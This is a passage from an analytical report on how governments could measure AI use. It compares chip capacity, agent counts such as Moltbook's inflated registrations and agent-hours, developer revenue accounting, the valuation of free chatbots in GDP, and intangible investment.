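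Zambians can use AI without any local chips because the model can run in another country. If a million Zambians each received 10,000 tokens of output a day, they would need 10 billion tokens a day in total. At 400,000 tokens a second, one of Epoch AI's racks can produce about 35 billion a day, so less than a third of a rack would be enough. If the requests were as long as an agent's, each rack would produce about a fortieth as much, and the country would need 12 racks, or fewer than 900 chips. It would need more for the busiest hours, but they would still take up only a small part of a data centre in Johannesburg or Virginia.

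Ireland is closer to the opposite case, since much of the computing there is for people who live elsewhere. A minister who ranked the two countries by capacity would learn where the machines are and could use that to plan power supply. To find out how many people use AI, the minister would need surveys or provider records that sort users by country.

The zero still shows how exposed Zambia is to decisions made abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states with AI chips on their territory are better placed to impose their rules on AI systems, because they can inspect a data centre or shut it down. Zambia's government can't do either. If the foreign companies that serve its users withdrew or blocked the country, most use would end the same day, apart from small models that people run on their own devices. Neither a survey of users nor a token total would have shown this exposure.

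## Running instances and agents

Chip counts show how much AI could run in a country. A government could count agents to estimate how much is running, but the result can differ by a factor of a thousand or more depending on which meaning of "agent" it uses.

A configured agent product is a model plus the instructions, tools and permissions set up for a kind of work. A registered agent identity is an account, key or listed name under which an agent acts. An instance is a single running copy of a model. One product can have many identities, and an identity can have many instances or none.

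### What the insurer would report

At the insurer in the opening example, 300 staff start 1,500 agent jobs a day, and each job lasts 24 minutes. If they all use the same claims agent, the insurer has one configured product. Over an eight-hour day, about 75 instances run at once. So if a ministry asks the insurer how many agents it has, the answer could be 1 product, 75 running instances or 1,500 daily jobs.

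The number of running instances, 75, is the hardest of these to measure because it depends on the time period. The 75 is an average over eight hours. The average over 24 hours is 25, and the count at three in the morning is zero. If all 300 staff start a job at nine o'clock, the count is 300 for the next 24 minutes. A faster model that finishes each job in 12 minutes would lower the eight-hour average to 37.5 for the same work. A country's count of running instances could therefore fall in a year when firms were handing more work to agents.

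Whoever manages the insurer's accounts decides the number of identities. One company account gives 1, an account for each worker gives 300, and a new identity for every job gives 1,500 a day.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

A count of registered identities can reach almost any number when registration is free. Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and within days showed 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that it listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. A simple script could register millions of agents, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person.

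Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, wrote in a post quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV that his agent had just registered 500,000 users on Moltbook. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) gives the number as 1 million, at a time when the site was showing 1.6 million users. If those accounts were still in the total, his agent had created between about a third and nearly two-thirds of them.

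De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected the site's posts and comments up to 6 October 2026. Their data give much smaller numbers:

| What is counted on Moltbook | Number | When |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million | early February |
| Agents that had ever posted or commented | 184,909 | by 6 October |
| Agents posting or commenting in the busiest week | about 124,000 | soon after launch |
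| Agents posting or commenting in a recent week | under 12,400 | early October |
| Human owners | about 17,000 | early February |

Meanwhile, the number of agents registered on Moltbook went up. A screenshot of the homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than 2.8 million. Accounts stay on the list after their owners lose interest, so the total can keep growing while fewer agents are active. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 92.7% of the agents that had acted at least five times stopped acting within a 40-day window. The comparable figure for people on Reddit is 40 to 50%.

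Even the 184,909 include an unknown number of scripts and people. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by the timing of their posts. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. It wakes the agent on a timer, typically every four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and one prompted by a person should post less regularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Among 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% were regular enough to look autonomous (below 0.5), 36.8% looked human-prompted (above 1.0), and the rest were in between.

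Li checked this against a natural experiment. After a security breach, the site shut down for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% were of the irregular type, which fits the idea that their owners were paying close attention. But irregular timing doesn't always mean that a person is typing prompts. *Form Without Function* found that 99 of the 100 most active agents were irregular because they acted in bursts, with less than a second between actions, and then went idle. The busiest acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Li's method would probably class such an account as human-prompted even though it is a plain script.

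The timer also means that few of these agents are running at any moment. If each visit takes a minute, 24,000 agents that wake every four hours amount to an average of 100 running instances.

### Lists of agent products

Products are harder to fabricate in large numbers, since each has a maker and usually a web page. The most careful list is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates found by AI research tools and compared these with older lists.

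They decline to define "agent", because existing definitions are vague and differ between fields. Instead, they include a product if it has four properties to a significant degree: it works with little human oversight, breaks a high-level goal into steps, changes things in its environment and adapts to new tasks. Two of these have practical tests: the product must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, and it must be able to write to a computer as well as read from it. This approach seems useful for a statistical office too, because clerks who disagree about what an agent is could still agree on whether a product makes three tool calls.

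The remaining criteria keep the list short. The product must have drawn at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or its developer must be worth at least $1 billion or belong to one of several named transparency or safety initiatives. It must also be open to the public, usable without programming skills and general in purpose. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is included because it can do general tasks by writing code, while GitHub Copilot is excluded because it is only for coding. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, counts as one product no matter how many agents they build. The insurer's claims agent would not be counted in the Index because it is internal and specialised.

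Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each product, or 1,350 in all, and found nothing for 227 of them. The gaps were worst in safety, where 135 of 240 entries had no public information. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no testing by outsiders for 23. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. None of the Index's six categories covers how many people use a product or how many copies are running. Its only measures of popularity are searches and stars, which Staufer and colleagues warn favour consumer products over business ones.

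AIAgentsList.com, a public directory, lists more than 600 "agentic" systems and products, 20 times as many as the Index. Most of the gap comes from different inclusion criteria, which also affect the Index's own totals. The 2025 edition covers fewer systems than the 2024 edition because Staufer and colleagues tightened the criteria to study each product in more depth. They also found that companies were releasing qualifying products at an increasing rate, so comparing the two editions' totals would wrongly suggest that the number of agents was falling.

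Official registers provide another unit to count. The EU's AI Act requires companies to register certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. This kind of register covers systems based on their area of use, so it includes some that are not agents and leaves out agents that book flights.

### Dividing the chips by the needs of one agent

Since nobody outside the companies can see most instances, some analysts estimate how many the world's chips could support:

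agents supported = chips × share available for agents × agents per chip

*Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?* (2025) reports that analysts at the bank Barclays estimated the AI industry could support between 1.5 billion and 22 billion agents. They expected about 16 million AI chips to be online in 2025 and assumed that roughly 20% of them, or 3.2 million, could serve agents.

Both ends of the range assume the same 3.2 million chips, which works out to about 470 agents per chip at the bottom and about 6,900 at the top. The whole difference comes from how much computing each agent needs, which depends on the model. Models that need more computing, such as OpenAI's o1, give a low figure, and those that need less, such as DeepSeek's R1, give a high one. The analysts put the gain from moving to more efficient models at "15x more users", which is close to the ratio between the two ends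 of the range (22 ÷ 1.5 is 14.7).

The word "users" suggests that the agents in the estimate are assistants that someone consults now and then. The number is much smaller for agents that work without a break. At Epoch AI's estimated speed for a recent Nvidia rack, one chip reads and writes about 50,000 tokens a second. The insurer's agents use about 280 tokens a second while they run, so one chip could run about 180 of them, and 3.2 million chips could run about 580 million. Ege Erdil estimates that an agent running full time uses 700 million tokens a week, which would reduce the total to about 140 million. Both totals would be lower still because most of the chips in use in 2025 were slower than the ones in that rack.

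All of these figures are upper limits. The Barclays analysts noted that most of the capacity they were counting was running chatbots. A government could use the method to reject physically impossible claims, but Moltbook's figure of 1.5 million agents would have fallen well below the limit.

### Agent-hours

A better measure might be the time that instances spend working. An agent-hour is one instance working for one hour, so for any period:

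agent-hours = average number running × hours in the period

The insurer's agents work 600 agent-hours a day, whether calculated from an average of 75 agents over eight hours or 25 over 24 hours. The total also changes little when agents divide up their work. If the claims agent starts handing each job to four sub-agents, which work at the same time for six minutes each while it waits, the number of instances started rises from 1,500 to 7,500 a day. The agent-hours stay at 600, or rise to 750 if the claims agent's waiting time counts. A copy that lasts three seconds adds less than a thousandth of an agent-hour.

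OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest well-documented use of agents, in which the company solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, which comes to roughly 880,000 agent-hours. The insurer would need almost six years of working days to use that many.

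The figure of 880,000 agent-hours is rough. It is likely too high for this group, which probably didn't have 10,000 members from the beginning because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way. But it leaves out the hours of separate groups that worked on other versions of the problem. OpenAI's token count suggests that the order of magnitude is right. The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens. If the model wrote 100 tokens a second without pausing, that would take about 360,000 agent-hours, and agents also spend time waiting for code to run.

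Most other counts would have missed this work. OpenAI did it for itself, so it brought in no revenue, and it used a model that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes as "not available to the public". Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. A survey of firms would have recorded OpenAI as a user of AI both before and after this work. The Index leaves out internal systems. The hours appear only in OpenAI's own logs, so a government would need the company to report them, with internal work in a separate column.

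Agent-hours measure activity but are a poor guide to results. The same project also solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, using nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours. This second landmark result took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth of the Navier–Stokes total.

The measure's main weakness is that it falls when agents get faster. If the insurer's jobs take 12 minutes instead of 24, its agent-hours drop from 600 to 300 even though it does the same work. Providers could publish tokens per agent-hour next to the total, which would show when a fall came from faster models. They would also need a common rule for what to include. It might count a run only if the agent makes at least three tool calls without a person stepping in, as in the Index, and leave out time spent waiting for a person's approval. Even then, a company could inflate its total by running agents on pointless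 work, as some Amazon employees did when their employer ranked them by tokens.

### Identifiers and registers

Counting agents without the providers' logs requires recognising them, and most are hard to recognise. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products they studied had no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Seven publish fixed technical details that websites can use to identify them, and six present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that a site can verify where they came from. An online shop therefore can't work out how many of its visitors are agents.

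Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and colleagues have proposed giving agents identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) applies the idea to instances, such as one chat session with a particular model, much as an individual aircraft is identified separately from its type. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to find further information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID could link the activities of sub-agents to the agent that started them. A statistician could then count the insurer's 7,500 instances as 1,500 jobs.

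*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that summary statistics from agent identifiers could also show governments how much agents operate in high-risk settings. If agents had to show an ID when they move money, for example, banks could report what share of transfers agents make. For a financial regulator, this is probably more useful than the total number of agents, because it measures how much of a particular activity agents have taken over.

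Registration schemes work at the level of the product or the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for tiered registration, modelled on company law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its function, the company responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomous it is, and offers legal protections in return. A government could use such a register to find out how many agents handle insurance claims and which companies are responsible for them, but not how much the agents are used.

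Experts largely accept that agents should be traceable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Governments have only partly put this into practice. According to *AI Identity* (2026), China relies on attributing AI output to its source and on registering AI services. A register of services does not necessarily show how many agents each one runs. Guidance on agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has each organisation keep its own registry of trusted agents, so a national total would require adding up thousands of private lists. The United States has no federal law on AI identity.

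One objection to counting agents by their IDs is privacy. If an agent keeps the same ID everywhere, websites can link its owner's activity across services such as a pharmacy and a bank, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Short-lived IDs reduce this risk, but one agent may then be counted many times. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Local IDs reveal less about the owner, but an agent that uses five services may have five of them. The issuer of the IDs can remove the duplicates, so it would have to do the counting and pass on only totals.

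Evasion is harder to deal with. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that hostile users may easily remove some identifiers, such as watermarks, and someone running an open-weight model at home doesn't have to attach one at all. The agents a government most wants to know about are therefore the most likely to be missing from its count. Werbach's legal protections would give honest companies a reason to register, and businesses could refuse to deal with agents that have no ID. But rewarding registration also attracts registrations that don't correspond to actual agents, as happened on Moltbook, where the only benefit was a place on a website.

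Some copies start and stop within seconds. If the insurer had to enter every job in an official register, this one company with 1,000 staff would file about 375,000 entries a year, nearly all for agents that had already stopped. Other copies would never appear in the register. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that agents start sub-agents and pass their credentials down the chain, and that systems rarely verify the links cryptographically. A hundred sub-agents sharing one agent's key look like a single agent.

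These objections mostly concern instances. A register could list the insurer's claims agent once, under the company responsible for it, and the provider could report 600 agent-hours a day for that entry.

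## Revenue, and services that are given away

Counting agent-hours would require a new report from every provider, but companies already record their revenue. However, "AI revenue" can mean three different amounts, and for a fast-growing company one of them can be twice another.

Recognised revenue is the value of the services a company delivered in a period, whenever the customer pays. If a firm pays $1,200 in December for a one-year subscription that starts in January, the seller recognises $100 a month. Annualised revenue, also called run-rate revenue, is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. Customer spending is what the final users of AI pay, whichever company sends the bill.

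Willison quotes a Reuters column with Anthropic's formula for annualised revenue, which multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by 13, multiplies a month's subscriptions by 12, and adds the two. If customers buy $100 million of usage in 28 days and pay $20 million for a month's subscriptions, the annualised figure is $1.54 billion.

Willison notes that Anthropic said it had a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, a figure that describes December. Its recognised revenue for the whole year was $4.585 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

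Annualised and recognised revenue also diverge when growth stops. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its recognised revenue for July to September was $10 billion. If sales stay flat through December, recognised revenue for the next quarter will be about $12.5 billion, and the quarterly accounts will show 25% growth in a period when sales weren't growing.

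| Developer | Recognised revenue, July–September 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Latest annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | about 12 times | $81 billion (31 October) |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | almost 3 times | about $50 billion (end of November) |

Anthropic's quarterly figure comes from the documents for its planned stock-market listing, and the interim accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The annualised figure rests on internal data that no outsider has checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its quarterly figure comes from an unnamed source cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Google's AI income is mixed into its cloud and advertising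 businesses, so a comparable third row is hard to add.

### One dollar in three sets of accounts

Suppose a law firm pays $1.00 for an AI research tool. The tool's maker spends 40 cents of that on a language model, which it buys through a cloud company. The cloud company keeps 8 cents and passes 32 cents to the model's developer. The total AI revenue recorded depends on how the cloud company and the developer do their accounts.

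| | Developer books only its share | Developer books the full sale |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's maker | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cloud company | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Developer | $0.32 | $0.40 |
| Total revenue | $1.72 | $1.48 |
| Customer spending | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Both totals are too high because the money for the model appears once in the tool maker's revenue and again further down the chain. National accounts avoid this by summing value added, which is each company's revenue minus what it paid other companies. Here that is 60 + 8 + 32 cents, or one dollar.

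Anthropic records the full price of Claude sales made through cloud partners and counts the partners' cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Under accounting rules, the choice depends on which company controls the service and is responsible to the customer for it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

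Switching to OpenAI's method would cut Anthropic's total by 6% to 10%, or $1.0 to $1.7 billion of third-quarter revenue, a source familiar with its finances told Axios. Anthropic's published costs fit that estimate. It counts the partners' share as a sales and marketing cost (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). All its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships came to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). That is under 20% of revenue, so the partners' share must be under 20% too.

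The double counting gets worse if a government also counts sales of computing. The developer in the example might spend 20 of its 32 cents on renting chips from the same cloud company, which would report those 20 cents as AI revenue too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, and Anthropic owes the three of them at least $269 billion for computing over the coming years, according to Rijo. Amazon and Google are also shareholders, so some of the AI sales they report may be their own investment coming back to them rather than money from AI users.

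### The case for counting money

Revenue has some advantages over tokens or registered agents. Unlike a token, a dollar has the same definition in every company's accounts. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must have its annual accounts audited, and executives who falsify them can go to prison.

Revenue is also hard to inflate for long, because somebody has to pay. When Amazon's staff ran agents on pointless tasks, whoever sold the tokens may have earned more for a while, but Amazon could see the bill and had a reason to cut it. Moltbook's registered agents cost their owners nothing, so nobody had a reason to delete them.

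Sales records can also separate new customers from heavier use by existing ones. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Rijo, which usually means that the customers of a year ago now spend nine times as much as they did then. Anthropic's total revenue rose about 12-fold over the year to the third quarter, so roughly three-quarters of its revenue (9 ÷ 12.3) would come from customers it already had a year earlier. This estimate is rough because companies define retention differently and often leave out individual subscribers, but a survey that asks firms yes-or-no questions could not produce it at all.

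### Where revenue loses track of use

Revenue is price times quantity, so a fall in price can hide a rise in use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a million output tokens cost $60. In July 2024 it released GPT-4o mini, which scored nearly as well on a standard test of general knowledge (82% against 86%) and cost 60 cents per million. A customer who switched could buy 100 times as many output tokens for the same money.

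OpenAI's recent figures have the same problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes "aggressive price cuts" in 2026, so customers' use probably rose by more than revenue did. Annualised revenue was flat in October and November, which may mean that use stopped growing or that prices fell as fast as use rose, and revenue alone can't show which. Revenue can also rise by more than use, as in China, where average token prices roughly doubled in 2026 by CAICT's measure.

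Companies increasingly build AI into products that people already pay for. Brookings notes that when a supplier adds AI to a software package without changing the price, the improvement doesn't show up as higher output. The supplier's revenue doesn't change either.

In January 2025, Google dropped its $20 Gemini AI add-on, put Gemini into its standard office plan and raised the plan's price from $12 to $14 per user a month. For a customer who had bought both, the monthly bill per user fell from $32 to $14, and the part attributable to AI fell from $20 to perhaps $2. Everyone else on the plan gained access to Gemini. Measured by revenue, spending per AI customer would have fallen 90% just as the number of people with the tool jumped.

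The same month, Microsoft raised the American price of its personal office subscription from $6.99 to $9.99 a month and added its Copilot assistant. Microsoft could reasonably report $3 of AI revenue per subscriber, including subscribers who never open Copilot. It could also report the whole $9.99 as revenue from an "AI-powered" product, or report no AI revenue. A government that asked companies for their AI revenue without a rule for bundles would get answers of all three kinds.

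Revenue leaves out AI companies' use of their own models, such as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, because they don't charge themselves for it. If a company hands more of its research to its own models, its revenue may not change for months, even though this is the use of AI that many safety researchers most want to follow.

### Why national accounts miss free services

GDP counts what households buy at the price they pay, so a free chatbot adds nothing to household consumption. Spending on running the chatbot doesn't raise GDP either. Suppose a cloud company sells $10 of computing to a developer, which uses it to answer free users' questions. The cloud company's value added is $10. The developer has bought $10 of inputs and sold nothing, so its value added is minus $10, and the total is zero. If users had paid $10 for the same answers, GDP would have been $10 higher.

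OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American ChatGPT users in early 2026, and the advertisers' payments count as revenue for OpenAI. But national accounts treat advertising as a business cost of selling other products, such as shoes or insurance, so they still record no household consumption when people use chatbots for free.

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, estimated how much of ChatGPT's use falls outside measured consumption. They compared 15.5 million subscribers with 400 million weekly users and concluded that around 3% were paying, though those figures give 3.9%. The subscriber figure also seems to date from the end of 2024, some months before the user figure, and it covers only the standard paid plan.

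The share of users who pay has risen since then. In February 2026 OpenAI announced more than 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, which puts the share at about 5.6%. Over the same period the number of people using ChatGPT without paying, whom revenue figures miss, more than doubled, from about 385 million to about 850 million.

A worker may also use a free chatbot to write a report for an employer. Coyle and Poquiz point out that firms then use AI as an input to their own products, and statisticians can't trace which industries depend on it. If the worker saves an hour and the firm uses that hour to sell more, the benefit is included in GDP but can't be attributed to AI in the figures.

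Economists faced the problem of valuing free services before chatbots existed, with search engines, social media and online maps. Coyle and Poquiz list three remedies: recording the cost of providing the service as household consumption, asking people in experiments what the service is worth to them, and applying the price of a paid version.

### Counting the cost of supply

National accountants already value some free services at cost. A state school charges its pupils nothing, so they measure its output mostly by what it spends on teachers, buildings and supplies. The same rule would value a free chatbot at what its owner spends on running it.

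Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2017), in *Measuring the "Free" Digital Economy Within the GDP and Productivity Accounts*, tried a version of this for free content in the United States. They treated the content as a barter in which households receive articles, videos and games in exchange for putting up with advertising and marketing. They valued the content at what advertisers and marketers spend to supply it. On this basis, real GDP would have grown by 1.53% a year from 2005 to 2015, compared with the official 1.42%. The difference is small partly because free print content, such as newspapers, was shrinking while online content grew.

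Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 0.9 million H100 chips for serving users at the end of 2025. If such a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, running them all for a year would cost about $16 billion. Paying customers used part of that capacity, so by this rough estimate, serving ChatGPT's free users cost less than $16 billion.

This method is appealing because it uses invoices and fits the rules of the accounts, but it measures what a service costs, not what it does for people. If better chips halved the cost of an answer, recorded consumption would also halve, unless a price index corrected for the change. A wasteful company would appear to give its users more than an efficient one offering the same service.

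The cost of training a model is also hard to divide between free and paying users, because the same model serves both. If free users send 90% of the messages but only 40% of the tokens, a $1 billion training bill adds $900 million to household consumption when the cost is split by messages, or $400 million when it is split by tokens.

Brookings suggests another cost-based approach for AI that does household chores, valuing the hours it saves at what it would cost to hire someone. This estimate belongs in a satellite account, a separate set of official accounts linked to GDP that can use its own definitions. But existing household accounts value unpaid work by the hours people spend on it, a difficulty Brookings credits Coyle with identifying. If a family's AI plans all its meals, the family spends no hours on planning, so that method would value its meal planning at zero.

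### Asking what people would need to be paid

A choice experiment asks people to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a sum of money. Different people see different sums, and the sum that half of them would accept is the median value of the service.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, ran online choice experiments with American internet users. They offered people money to stay off Facebook for a month and told them that they would carry out one in every 200 people's choices. Those people had to stay off Facebook to get paid, so respondents had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and about $38 in 2017.

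When asked hypothetical questions about whole categories of service, the median respondent in 2017 wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year and $8,414 to give up email. Together that is more than half the median American's annual income, which suggests that such answers mean little when people can't imagine working without the service.

Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a 2025 newspaper article. American users wanted an average of about $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024. They compared this with about $7 billion of revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual value to American consumers at $172 billion by early 2026. That is growth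 of 77% in a little over a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in a year.

These estimates depend heavily on what people are asked. In *Valuing Facebook*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports a pilot survey in which the median user would pay only $1 a month to keep Facebook but wanted $59 to give it up. Under standard theory, the two amounts should be close for something that costs so little of a person's income. Sunstein suggests that some people who refuse to pay are protesting at being charged for something they have always had free. A similar protest may inflate the amount people demand to give it up. If the gap for chatbots were similarly wide, asking users what they would pay could shrink the $97 billion to a few billion.

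People may also misjudge the value of a service they use every day. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants' well-being improved slightly, and they valued Facebook up to 14% less afterwards. No similar trial supports the figures for generative AI.

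Some of the value of a service comes from not being left out of it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. This matters less for chatbots because people mostly use them alone, but a student may well want one mainly because classmates have one.

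Adding up the values people place on single products can also understate the total. A person who would happily switch from ChatGPT to Gemini may want $5 to give up ChatGPT and $5 to give up Gemini, but $98 to give up both. An official survey would have to ask about generative AI as a whole, as Collis and Brynjolfsson did, and statisticians couldn't divide the answer between companies.

Statisticians also can't add the $97 billion to GDP. GDP values bread at its price, even though a hungry person would pay far more for it, so adding the two would count the full benefit of chatbots but only the price of bread. Statisticians can report the figure alongside GDP as a measure of welfare, but it doesn't mean the economy grew by that amount.

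### Borrowing the price of the paid version

Homeowners pay no rent, so statisticians use the rents of similar homes to estimate what their homes would rent for, and count that amount as consumption in the national accounts. This is a very large item, and without it GDP would fall whenever a tenant bought the house they were living in.

Free use of ChatGPT can be valued at the price of a paid plan. The standard plan costs $20 a month in the United States, and at that price a year's use by 850 million free users would be worth $204 billion. OpenAI also began selling an $8 monthly plan there in January 2026, and at that price the total would be $82 billion. Both totals are several times the cost-based figure, which was below $16 billion.

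A rented house can be nearly identical to an owned one, but free chatbots have lower limits than paid ones and often use a weaker model. Free users have also chosen not to pay, which shows only that the extra features are worth less than $20 a month to them. Someone who declines the upgrade might still pay $30 if the free version disappeared, so the free version could be worth more than the paid price, and it could also be worth less.

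American prices are a poor guide for a service with users all over the world. From November 2025, OpenAI gave a free year of its cheaper paid plan to people in India who signed up for it.

The method works better where sellers compete on similar products. If several companies offered the same open-weight model and one of them charged nothing, the others' price would be a good estimate of the value of the free service. Such cases cover a small part of what people do with free chatbots.

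### What a revenue count would need

The experience with free services suggests that governments should use revenue to measure only the paid part of AI use. The three remedies give totals for the same chatbot that differ by more than a factor of ten. A single figure that combined sales with one of these estimates would mostly reflect the choice of method, and it would lose the main advantage of revenue, that an auditor can check it.

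Governments could start by measuring what buyers spend on AI. Coyle and Poquiz call transaction data on the AI services that firms purchase a first step, and say that statistical agencies don't yet collect it. Existing surveys group AI with other software. Adding a separate line for AI to the forms that already ask firms about software spending would measure customer spending directly and count the law firm's dollar once. The tool maker would also report its 40 cents, but statisticians could classify that as a purchase for resale and leave it out of the total.

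Sellers could supply the rest of the data. A useful return would give recognised revenue for the quarter, separating sales to final users from sales to companies that resell the model or build it into a product, and usage charges from subscriptions. For bundles, it could give how many customers have the AI feature and how many used it that month, without estimating how much of the price is for AI. Anthropic already publishes the share of its revenue that comes from usage, which was 80% in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen, so companies already have at least some of this information.

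The same return would record free use in users and tokens. A statistical office that also wanted a money value could repeat one choice experiment every year with the same wording. All the objections above would apply to each year's estimate, but the trend would be more reliable if the biases stayed about the same. Using revenue as a legal threshold would cause further problems. For example, a developer with hundreds of millions of free users can have very little revenue.

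If developers reported revenue and user numbers on the same form, governments could easily tell a price change from a drop in AI use. For example, if a developer with 10 million subscribers at $8 a month made the plan free, its revenue would fall by $960 million a year, but its count of free users would rise by 10 million in the same quarter.

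## Intangible assets and price indices in the national accounts

Even a complete record of AI revenue wouldn't show whether buyers got something lasting for their money, or how much AI the money bought. Statistical agencies faced both problems with earlier technologies, and their solutions are incomplete in ways that matter for AI.

### How software and research became investment

GDP includes what firms invest but leaves out what they use up in making other products. A delivery van counts as investment because it is used for years. Its fuel is intermediate consumption, and the price of the deliveries already includes the fuel's cost. Measured GDP therefore rises when a statistical office reclassifies a type of spending from intermediate consumption to investment.

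For much of the twentieth century, national accountants treated software and research like fuel, as inputs used up in production. The rules come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international manual that the United Nations and other bodies have revised every 15 to 25 years. The 1993 edition made computer software an asset, according to van de Ven (2022), and the 2008 edition added research and development. The United States adopted these changes in its GDP statistics in 1999 and 2013, respectively.

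Between those two dates, Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2006), in *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth*, estimated how much was still missing. They counted as investment any use of resources that reduces consumption now to raise it later. By this test, training a clerk is as much an investment as buying the clerk a computer. Accountants had objected that firms make many intangible assets in-house, leaving no invoice to check, and that nobody can see how old a piece of knowledge is. Corrado and colleagues replied that these features make an asset hard to measure but don't stop it from yielding output in later years.

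They listed software, research, product design, brands, staff training and reorganisation as intangible assets. For each, they estimated total spending and then the part with lasting effects. They counted only about 60% of advertising, for example, because an advertisement for this week's sale is soon worthless. On this basis, American businesses invested about $1 trillion in intangibles in 1999, roughly as much as in buildings and equipment. Software was less than 15% of the investment in intangibles.

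As of 2003, official US figures still left out as much as $800 billion a year of business investment in intangible assets. Including it would have raised measured US business output by about 12%, compared with 5% in the early 1950s. The gap had grown because firms had shifted their spending towards things the accounts didn't recognise as assets.

The $800 billion is a rough figure because its largest component, training and reorganisation, is among the hardest to measure. Corrado and colleagues had to estimate what share of managers' time goes to improving the firm. Since 2013, American GDP has included the research part of the total. Training and reorganisation still count as current costs, although firms that adopt AI probably have to spend a lot on both.

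### The productivity J-curve

When a firm reorganises, its accounts show the cost immediately and the gains later. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs above its starting point, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose the insurer with 1,000 staff produces $200 million of value added a year. When it adopts AI agents, it takes 50 people off claims for two years to redesign how the firm works. Their work is worth $10 million a year, but no customer pays for it. In the third year they return to claims, and everyone uses the new process.

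| Year | Staff on the redesign | Output in the accounts | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| First | 50 | $190 million | $200 million |
| Second | 50 | $195 million | $205 million |
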